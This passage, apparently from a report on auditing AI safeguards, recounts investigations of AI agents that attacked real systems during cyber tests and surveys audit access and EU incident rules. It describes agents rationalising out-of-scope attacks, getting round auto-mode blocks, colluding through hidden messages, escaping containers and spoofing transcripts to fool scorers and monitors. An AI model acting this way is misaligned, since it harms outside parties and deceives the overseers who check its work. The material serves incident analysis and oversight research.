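By 31 August, Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. It also acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the environment. In its full reassessment on 9 September, Anthropic concluded that the models had been misaligned in two ways. Their reasoning was biased, in that they interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified what they were doing, and they were reckless, in that they kept pursuing the task even when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic wrote that it should not have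 made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

The new evidence also made Mythos 5 the most serious case. Opus 4.7 had known its target was real but apparently thought it was authorised to attack it. The research model's decision to stop now looked partly like luck.

### The same evidence in and out of context

Anthropic's explanation still began with the models' reasoning. During the incident, Mythos 5 described 72% of its tool outputs as part of a simulation and did not address whether another 27% were simulated or real. It clearly identified only about 1% as signs of the real internet.

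Anthropic then showed each output on its own to separate instances of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The instances judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. The model could therefore recognise real systems, but something in the context of the run led it to a different conclusion.

The separate instances were answering a direct question, while the model in the run commented only when it chose to. This can't explain the gap, because when the model did take a position, it almost always judged the output to be simulated. The separate instances also had not seen the prompt, which contained a false statement about internet access. This difference is more serious, because anyone who trusted that statement would have judged more of the outputs to be simulated. An investigator could measure its effect by showing other instances the prompt and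 a single output, but none of the model's earlier actions.

The research model had a smaller gap. While debating whether the internet was real, it counted 31% of its observations as signs of a real system. Separate instances that judged the same observations in isolation counted 66%. The research model had tested whether the internet was real, which Mythos 5 never did systematically.

Anthropic acknowledges that written reasoning can leave out some of what influenced the model.

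### Questions to a paused run

Anthropic also cut the transcripts at various points, inserted a question from a person and sampled the model's answer. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 of 1,881 and was near zero when the model published the package.

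The false prompt alone does not easily explain the decline. The prompt was there from the beginning, and evidence of real systems accumulated during the run, so acknowledgement should have risen. Compaction, in which the system replaces a long history with a summary, may have affected the later figures, since the rate jumped back to about 40% after the second compaction. But most of the decline came before the first compaction.

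The answers were also inconsistent. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it retreated from the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%. The research model said in 225 of 300 answers that it would not proceed against a target it knew to be real. In 210 of those 225, it continued its task anyway, usually by arguing that the targets were simulated or by narrowing what it would do.

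In 75% of its answers, Opus 4.7 said it was authorised. When Anthropic then asked who had authorised it and whether that covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it did not have permission. Anthropic's main reservation about this method is that small changes in wording changed the answers, so it is hard to treat any one answer as a report of what the model believed during the run.

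### Resampling with edited evidence

Resampling relies less on a model's self-reports. Anthropic edited the evidence in the transcripts and replayed them many times from chosen points. If Mythos 5 had acted because it thought the internet was simulated, stronger evidence that the internet was real should have changed its behaviour.

Adding signs of a real system at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan mainly changed what the model wrote. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, while the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. In one run, it wrote that it might be looking at the real registry or a very complete simulation, and that it was proceeding regardless.

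The effect was much larger when Anthropic stated outright, in a line added to the latest tool output, that the system was a live host on the public internet. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Perhaps the model carried on as long as a simulation remained possible. It may also have responded mainly to whatever it had read last.

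A test by Anthropic supports the second explanation. Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took between this reminder and the point of action.

| Turns since the reminder | Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's continued activity overrides the instruction. This weakens its July claim that a prompt with a clear scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The Mythos 5 run had 1,881 actions, so an instruction at the start would have been far more than three turns back for nearly all of it. In a later simulation where the only solution lay outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. That simulation overstates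 how often this would happen in practice, because another AI was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

The other two models responded to different changes. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unedited runs and 67% of runs with a record showing that the company had existed for years, which makes sense because the model already knew the company was real. A notice that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read data. A firmer note from the operator lowered the rate to zero. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented that incident.

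For the research model, resampling undermined the most reassuring part of the July report. When rerun from the point where it had recognised a real company and stopped, the model stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have needed about 120 more actions to reach a 50% chance of stopping. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they are closely correlated, the model might never have stopped. But when the instructions let it end a broken task without penalty, the model always did so within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

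Anthropic notes that edited transcripts can't perfectly reproduce the original environment, and that another Claude model invented the tool results in the longer runs. It also notes that the earlier part of each transcript stayed in place, so the model may have been continuing earlier bad behaviour. The results therefore show what would have changed the model's behaviour late in a run, but are weaker evidence of what first caused that behaviour.

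### Signals inside the network

Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activations with two interpretability tools. One produces a written description of an activation, and the other measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. When Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, activations linked to words of doubt such as "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text. Of 234 actions in which the model called the environment simulated, 44 had an activation description suggesting that the environment was real.

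The first tool can produce false descriptions, and the second produces only scores for single words. Some of the descriptions also have an innocent explanation. A phrase such as "building a justification for continuing" might describe an answer in which the model gave reasons to continue. Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence that the model's statements didn't match its internal state, and as inconclusive on their own.

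Anthropic still trusts the written reasoning and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is surprising after the July mistake, but Anthropic also has the most confidence in comparisons between conditions, such as the resampling tests. Other AI models graded most of the outputs, and a grader that is consistently too strict or too lenient distorts a single rate more than the difference between two rates.

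### Which missing layers would have caught the incidents

Anthropic ran several safeguards over the transcripts of the first three incidents to see whether they would have intervened. The percentages below are shares of the model's actions or turns.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live blocking monitors | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Cyber classifiers, reading actions only | Over 40% flagged | Over 40% flagged | Over 40% flagged |
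| Auto mode in Claude Code | 66% blocked | 55% blocked | 7% blocked |
| Offline monitor | About 1% flagged | About 50% flagged | Incident flagged |
| Offline monitor without the model's reasoning | About 50% flagged | Not reported | Nothing flagged |

The live monitors stop a run when a model probes its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Anthropic built them after the incidents to catch this kind of behaviour, so their success on those incidents is weaker evidence that they work than success on new ones would be.

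The cyber classifiers, which normally block hacking requests, would have stopped all three runs almost immediately. They fired within the first 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. Blocking the runs would have prevented the harm but also the test, which is why Anthropic switches the classifiers off for such tests. Even when given only the actions, they flagged many turns before the models reached the public internet, so the result doesn't show that they can distinguish an attack on a permitted target from an attack on an unauthorized one.

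Auto mode would probably have stopped two of the three incidents. It denies individual actions and lets the agent try something else, so a 66% block rate does not mean a 66% chance of preventing harm. In a limited number of resampled runs, Mythos 5 often tried to get around the blocks with simple changes, while Opus 4.7 generally gave up on the real target. Auto mode asks the user after three consecutive denials, and Anthropic thinks the attacks would have been very unlikely to continue without the user's knowledge. But users may still approve an action they know about, as most testers did with dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of permission prompts.

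The offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. Removing the model's reasoning from the transcript raised the share of actions the monitor flagged from about 1% to about 50%. Removing the reasoning had the opposite effect for the research model, because the monitor caught that incident only when it could read the model's acknowledgement of the harm. Arslan found the same trade-off when withholding agents' conclusions from an auditor. A company could run such a monitor with and without the reasoning and review anything flagged in either run, though this would produce more false alarms.

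In July, Anthropic had said more broadly that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour. This was true of the cyber classifiers in the three incidents tested, but not of every safeguard, and the September results don't cover the fourth incident. The July assurance also doesn't cover partners with access to Mythos 5, which, as Anthropic noted in August, runs without cyber safeguards.

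### A training decision

One layer, the model's own training, was present in every run. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, but it identified a decision that probably made Mythos 5 worse. It had trained two versions of the model, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible instead of getting around the obstacle. Anthropic worried that these exercises made the model lazy, and its employees found the version without them much more usable, so it released that one.

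Anthropic now considers this a mistake. It later took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it on a broader set of such exercises. The average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the most biased, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5 scored 4.1. The comparison covers only 12 scenarios, and the two branches may have differed in other ways.

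Newer models also did better, but the evidence is harder to interpret. In tests where Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

### A similar incident without the misconfiguration

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model acted outside the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project. An accidentally open network can't explain this incident, although tighter containment would still have prevented it.

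Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, also used resampling. They made up to 16 edits to the summary from which the model resumed its work, each adding information that stated or suggested that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

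Anthropic's one-line statement always stopped the original upload. AISI's edits may have had a different effect because of where the information appeared. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool output, while AISI's edits were part of a longer summary. This explanation would fit the fading effect of the scope reminder, but the two experiments used different incidents, so the comparison is only suggestive.

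AISI's results make it less likely that Anthropic's test set-up or choice of methods caused the biased reasoning. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. But the newer Anthropic models suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

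### Whether the two explanations conflict

In September, as in July, Anthropic believed that isolating the network would have prevented the incidents. A model that refused to touch systems outside the exercise would also have prevented them. The open network and the model's conduct are therefore both but-for causes, and evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

Anthropic's July and September explanations conflict over whether the model's training did its job. In July, Anthropic largely excused the models because they were acting on false information. By September, it had found that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence as real, and that it often carried on even when it acknowledged that its target might be real. The later judgement rests on much better evidence, at least for Mythos 5, but a single label for all the incidents would hide differences between them. For Opus 4.7, the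 resampling results point more to the missing limits in the prompt, and the research model might have left early if the harness had given it a way to.

Calling the incidents "closer to" one kind of failure adds little, because both causes were necessary and no experiment can measure which one an incident is closer to. The right repair depends on where the model will run. Isolation is the obvious first repair for a test environment because it works with any model, and AISI (2026) likewise holds that such environments must prevent harm however the models behave. But a customer's coding agent often needs network access, so isolation can't replace the model's good judgement there.

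### A developer investigating itself

Anthropic trained the models, commissioned the tests, chose the methods and designed the graders. It could not check all of the graders' outputs by hand, and it had an interest in finding that newer models had already improved. But it published conclusions that reflect badly on it, including one about the training decision, and released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis. It has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate all four incidents.

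Anthropic's first search shows why outside checks matter. In July, the company used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, reported three incidents and dated the earliest to April. The search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, including the one that contained the January incident. Anthropic discovered this set in August while gathering material for METR.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. If the search detects a share s of such incidents, and detections are independent, it finds all four with probability s⁴. Finding all four therefore rules out only detection rates below about 47%, with 95% confidence. Even this is weaker evidence about unknown incidents,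 because Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

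## What outside auditors can establish with different access

Anthropic could rerun its models on edited transcripts and read their activations because it owns the models. An outside auditor can do only what a developer permits, and each kind of access helps answer different questions about layered safeguards.

| What the auditor can use | What the auditor can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
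| Outputs only | How often the whole system answers the harmful requests tested | Which layer stopped the rest |
| Every layer's inputs and verdicts | Which layer acted and, if all layers judge every case, how often they miss together | Why the target model proposed the action |
| The model without its safeguards | What the guards add, and how much harm could follow if someone got past them | How the guards hold up against an attacker who adapts to them |
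| The model's internals | Whether a layer relies on a misleading cue, and hints that written reasoning is incomplete | Whether anyone breached a requirement |
| Documents and staff | What each layer should do, who chose its settings, and whether public claims match private ones | Whether the layers work as the documents describe |

The debate about access has mostly concerned the model alone. In 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argued that auditors need more than a model's outputs. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), Cen and Alur argued the same year that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs. The two positions are compatible. The 2026 paper also cites an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with only API access did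 not.

### Trading access for data or computing power

Goyal and colleagues tested how far an auditor can compensate for limited access with more queries or more computing power. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to perform the audit. They varied how much of the target model the probe could access (from the output alone to most or all of the hidden layers), how many queries it could use, and how many parameters it had. Then they drew curves through the combinations that gave equally good audits. If a curve connects deep access and few queries to shallow access and many queries, the auditor can make up for shallower access with more queries.

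They applied this to three tasks. In the first, the probe estimates a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. In the second, it detects when a developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. In the third, it detects lies told by four open-weight language models. The score for the last two tasks is the chance that the probe ranks a random dishonest response above a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

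| Task | Deeper access | More queries | A larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Cuts the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cuts the error by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Cuts the error by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Substituted responses | Raises the score from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Help up to about 100 per model, once the probe sees more than the prediction | Rarely helps |
| Lies | The first hidden layer adds 0.13, and each further layer 0.01 or less | Add 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 |

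In lie detection, more data can make up for much of the missing access. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, the probe scored 0.90 on average, close to the 0.92 it reached with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With both the larger set and the hidden layer, it scored 0.98. But these scores are for the kind of lie the probe was trained on. On other kinds, it averaged only 0.67 even with full access and the most data, and adding data usually made the result slightly worse.

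A probe with access only to the model's predictions could not detect substituted responses, however many queries it made. The developer had chosen each false answer to look plausible, so the predictions alone contained no sign of the substitution.

None of these tasks involves safeguards, but the results suggest how access would matter when auditing them. A stack's overall miss rate is an average over outputs, like the fairness gap, so an auditor can estimate it more precisely by sending more requests. Attribution is closer to the second task. More requests can't distinguish the four companies in the earlier example if their outputs match. An auditor who can't get the guard's verdicts should therefore ask for a test with the guard off rather than more requests.

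The first two tasks used small classifiers trained on synthetic data. The curves show the best of 64 runs on the test data, so they overstate typical performance. The numbers are therefore a poor basis for setting access rules.

### Six days at OpenAI

An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows what access, data and computing power mean in practice. In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a string called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

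OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt is from Redwood Research and was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and talked in some depth with nine of its researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

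The investigators could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly. They also couldn't query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated the model after the incident and said its own researchers had no access either.

The two sides agreed on seven questions.

| Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | The internal research model (about 95% of agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) |
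| What were their instructions? | ExploitGym tasks that allowed only the specified flaw |
| What happened, and when? | Message board on 8 July, working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, control of a Hugging Face server on 11 July |
| What was their reasoning? | Most sought information about how the benchmark scored them, and many acknowledged that the attack was out of scope |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Yes, mainly from automated checks and rarely from people |
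| Did they collaborate? | Yes, with more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Did the benchmark contribute? | Yes, partly because many of its tasks were impossible |

### How METR reconstructed the causes

ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, which led them to Artifactory, the repository from which OpenAI's agents installed software. Artifactory doesn't keep its users' activity separate, so the agents could leave one another messages in folder names.

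Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about this scorer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

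Wijk and colleagues say these conditions contributed to the incident, and the transcripts support this. But the investigators couldn't rerun the research model with solvable tasks, or with an accurate description of the scorer, to see whether the attack would still happen. Their account of the causes therefore relies on a well-documented sequence of events, without the kind of resampling Anthropic used on its own incidents.

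There had also been a warning. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory, where they were already leaving one another messages. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI paused some evaluations and switched to a fresh copy of the software, which erased the messages. It approved a restart on 7 July. METR saw one transcript from before the switch and relied on OpenAI's word that METR was missing no critical steps between that transcript and the switch.

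### Testing whether the evidence was complete

OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators could not directly tell what the selection omitted, but they also had a copy of the message board, so they drew messages from it at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one.

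The investigators could trace only three of 15 sampled messages about the attack to their author. OpenAI traced six with a more detailed search, and its own larger test suggested that the transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for the board's address. With the combined set of about 1,300, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and nearly all the others to an agent in the set. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

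Auditors could use the same method on a stack of safeguards. In the storage example, an auditor could sample deletions from the database's own log and look for each one in the gate's log. A deletion with no matching entry either bypassed the gate or went through it but is missing from its records.

### The falsified transcripts

The investigators learned only on their third visit that some transcripts contained false entries. Agents that expected a scorer to read their transcripts had tried to make their cheating look legitimate. They broke out of the containers where their commands ran and interfered with the software that executed those commands.

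On 9 July, an agent shared a method for adding false text to a command's output. By 11 July, agents could suppress the real output and then replace the command itself, so the transcript showed one command while another ran. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript recorded "SPOOFTEST".

METR's first search for deception had missed these cases. The investigators noticed some examples while following up on that search, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol check every transcript for tampering. It found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The true number is probably higher, because the check missed some known cases, including one by the agent that started the message board.

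The method helped the investigators because agents had to set up the deception with commands that the transcript recorded, and they often described the results in their reasoning, which they showed no interest in falsifying. All the false entries METR found were small, obvious tests. It found no agent that had erased earlier parts of its real transcript, although many looked for a way to do so. The investigators acknowledge that sufficiently good tampering might leave no trace, but they would have expected to see some intermediate attempts.

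One agent tested the method on a command that should have created a file. The transcript showed the expected kind of entry, but the file didn't exist, so an auditor with a saved copy of the file system could have caught the discrepancy.

### What METR could not determine

The agreed scope left the largest gap for an audit of layered safeguards. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the adequacy of the planned repairs. Wijk and colleagues mention only in passing that the classifiers for hacking requests, which OpenAI had switched off for the test, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Their report explains the agents' conduct in detail but can't show which layer should have stopped it.

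The investigators lacked the evidence to settle other questions. A large group of agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. They think it unlikely that agents altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, but agents had administrator access to the system by 19 July.

The investigators also had to rely on AI because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, most of which nobody could check closely. It made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but aren't confident that they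 would have noticed any.

METR published a framework for such investigations on 28 July, a day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. Six of the seven questions closely resemble ones in the framework, and OpenAI requested the one about the benchmark. The OpenAI investigation left out the framework's questions about whether an incident belongs to a wider pattern, whether the agents would do something worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour and what could correct it. These questions matter most for deciding whether the model's own training has failed as a safeguard, and an investigator would probably need to run the model and examine its training data to answer them.

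As of 23 November 2026, METR's public list of updates included no findings from its investigation of Anthropic's four incidents.

### What a review of documents can verify

Some outside reviews consist mainly of reading documents. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR also assessed Anthropic's redactions, including whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them, and tried to mark where its conclusions depended on non-public evidence.

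A reviewer with these materials can judge whether the conclusions follow from the evidence and whether the public version omits anything important. But the reviewer still depends on the developer's account of its tests. For example, if the report gives a monitor's miss rate, the reviewer can spot a bad calculation but not a biased set of test cases that the report doesn't describe.

Comparing the private and public versions of a report can show what the public version leaves out. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. One of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Readers of the public version alone could not have known how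 close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Working inside the company

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and a workspace. Their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). OpenAI also announced embedded assessors in November.

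Auditors inside a company can attack a single layer directly. METR reported two such exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. In each, one or two people spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems that monitor the company's internal agents, and they found new vulnerabilities. Such attacks give direct evidence of a monitor's weaknesses, which neither a document review nor a test of the finished product would provide.

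Inside access can also support conclusions that the public can't check. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for more than eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR could publish this estimate, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

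### Who controls publication

| | OpenAI investigation, August 2026 | Anthropic research study, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer could redact | Any non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms of the work | Any non-public information |
| What METR could disclose about redactions | Whether important information was missing | Whether Anthropic had used its right, and whether findings depended significantly on redacted information |
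| What the developer removed | All but thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and various technical details | Most of the evidence METR had found most informative |

The terms METR describes for these two projects include no veto. The Japanese report also says that Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's risk analyses. According to EconoTimes, the October arrangement lets Anthropic require redactions of "certain sensitive findings", which sounds narrower than its right over any non-public information in the November study. Almost everything an investigator learns inside a company is non-public, so a company that fully used the broader right could come close to having a veto.

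METR's right to disclose redactions limits this power. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states in its first paragraph that most of the key evidence is missing and gives Anthropic's reason, that the information could help other developers advance faster. A table lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are relying on METR's judgement, although they can't check that judgement.

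None of the terms METR describes gives OpenAI a right to delay publication, but OpenAI's review of drafts still took time. The investigators submitted their last major revision on 19 August, received OpenAI's final edits on 24 August and published two days later, at the same time as OpenAI's own account. Much of the earlier delay came from OpenAI repeatedly inviting the investigators back, which greatly improved the evidence.

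A company can also influence a report without redacting anything. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their main conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers should give less weight to the report's tone, and to its praise of OpenAI's openness, than to its counts and methods.

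### Why developers limit access and auditors want more

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Goyal and colleagues add that outsiders have used even ordinary API access to extract training data and copy a model's abilities. An auditor with more access is also another target for thieves. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

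These reasons justify some secrecy towards the public, but they're weaker grounds for withholding evidence from a small team on the company's premises. The OpenAI investigators read unredacted transcripts on site, and OpenAI could still keep technical details out of the published report.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because some of the most serious risks may arise while a developer uses a model internally, often long before release. Many risks also depend on the procedures and controls around the model. The Hugging Face attack fits this argument, since most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Apollo was working to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

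An auditor needs more than access to be effective. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, also stressed expertise and repeatable tests. Redactions make tests harder to repeat, because another team can't redo a calculation without the data.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR lacks independence, enough staff and any authority Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to decline the audit.

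METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold shows that these ties haven't kept it from publishing unwelcome conclusions. The point about authority is harder to answer, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors over an unwelcome finding, while a developer that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it unless a law or contract prevents it.

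## Checking compliance when several layers and companies are involved

An auditor with secure access still needs a requirement to check the evidence against, and many requirements for AI safeguards are too vague to test. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, quote a 2025 commitment by Anthropic that it "may also solicit external expert input" before making final decisions about a model's capabilities and safeguards. An auditor could never show that Anthropic broke this commitment, because "may" leaves the company free not to ask anyone. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies state the conditions under which they will consult experts.

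### Turning a commitment into a test

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains commitments that are easier to test. Developers sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted its safety chapter, which is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the European Commission.

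Under Commitment 9, signatories must look for serious incidents involving their models, including in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and report them to the authorities. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, the first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report is due within five days. An auditor could break down that part of the commitment as follows.

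| Part of the test | For a cyberattack involving the developer's model |
|---|---|
| Layer | Later monitoring, including channels through which outsiders can report problems |
| Action class | Actions by the model that contribute to a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Threshold | A first report within five days after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
| Evidence | The first alert or complaint, staff messages about it, and the report itself, all with dates |
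| Breach | The developer knew but reported late, left out required details or never reported, and no exceptional circumstances excuse it |

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that it had been attacked, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. As a signatory of the Code, OpenAI had five days to report to the authorities after first learning of its models' involvement. Its report was due by 21 July if it learned on 16 July, and by 18 July if it learned on 13 July. The public announcement can't settle whether OpenAI met the deadline, because it doesn't establish when OpenAI learned of the involvement or when it reported to the authorities.

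A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident gives more time to companies with poor monitoring, because they learn of incidents later. Auditors therefore need to test separately whether a company meets its duty to look for incidents. An auditor could send simulated complaints through the public reporting channel and measure how many reach the incident team, and how quickly.

The final report must include a root cause analysis that covers any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. A signatory with several layers therefore has to try to attribute the failure, even though this is difficult. If its report names only the guard, an auditor should ask why the other layers didn't stop the action either.

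### When a miss is a breach

Whether a single miss breaches an obligation depends on the kind of duty.

| Kind of duty | Example for the storage agent | What one missed deletion proves |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The agent never deletes live customer data | A breach, if the agent deleted such data |
| Rate | The gate misses at most 1% of forbidden deletions | Very little |
| Process | The developer tests the gate before every update | Nothing about whether the developer ran the test |

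Outcome duties are the simplest to check, but a developer can meet or breach one through luck alone. A company can fulfil a process duty by running every required test and still have a poor gate.

For a rate duty, the parties also have to decide who must prove what. Suppose the auditor tests the gate on 100 forbidden deletions. If its true miss rate were exactly 1%, it would miss three or more about 8% of the time and four or more about 2% of the time. Four misses are therefore enough to show a breach at the usual 5% level, but three are not. Showing compliance takes 299 cases without a miss, so even a perfect score on 100 isn't enough. With zero to three misses, the auditor can prove neither breach nor compliance, so the contract should specify which of the two to assume.

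Reporting duties apply before anyone has established fault. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, an indirect causal link between a system and the harm is enough to require a report under the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk AI systems. For example, an AI system's incorrect medical analysis is reportable even if it causes harm only after a clinician acts on it. For the most advanced general-purpose models, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. An auditor who counted reports as breaches would penalise the companies that look hardest for incidents.

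### What the law requires in December 2026

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the "high-risk" systems that companies use in areas such as hiring and credit. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU published amendments to the Act on 24 July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 and expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models.

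| Law or code | Safeguards and records | Serious incidents and their causes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
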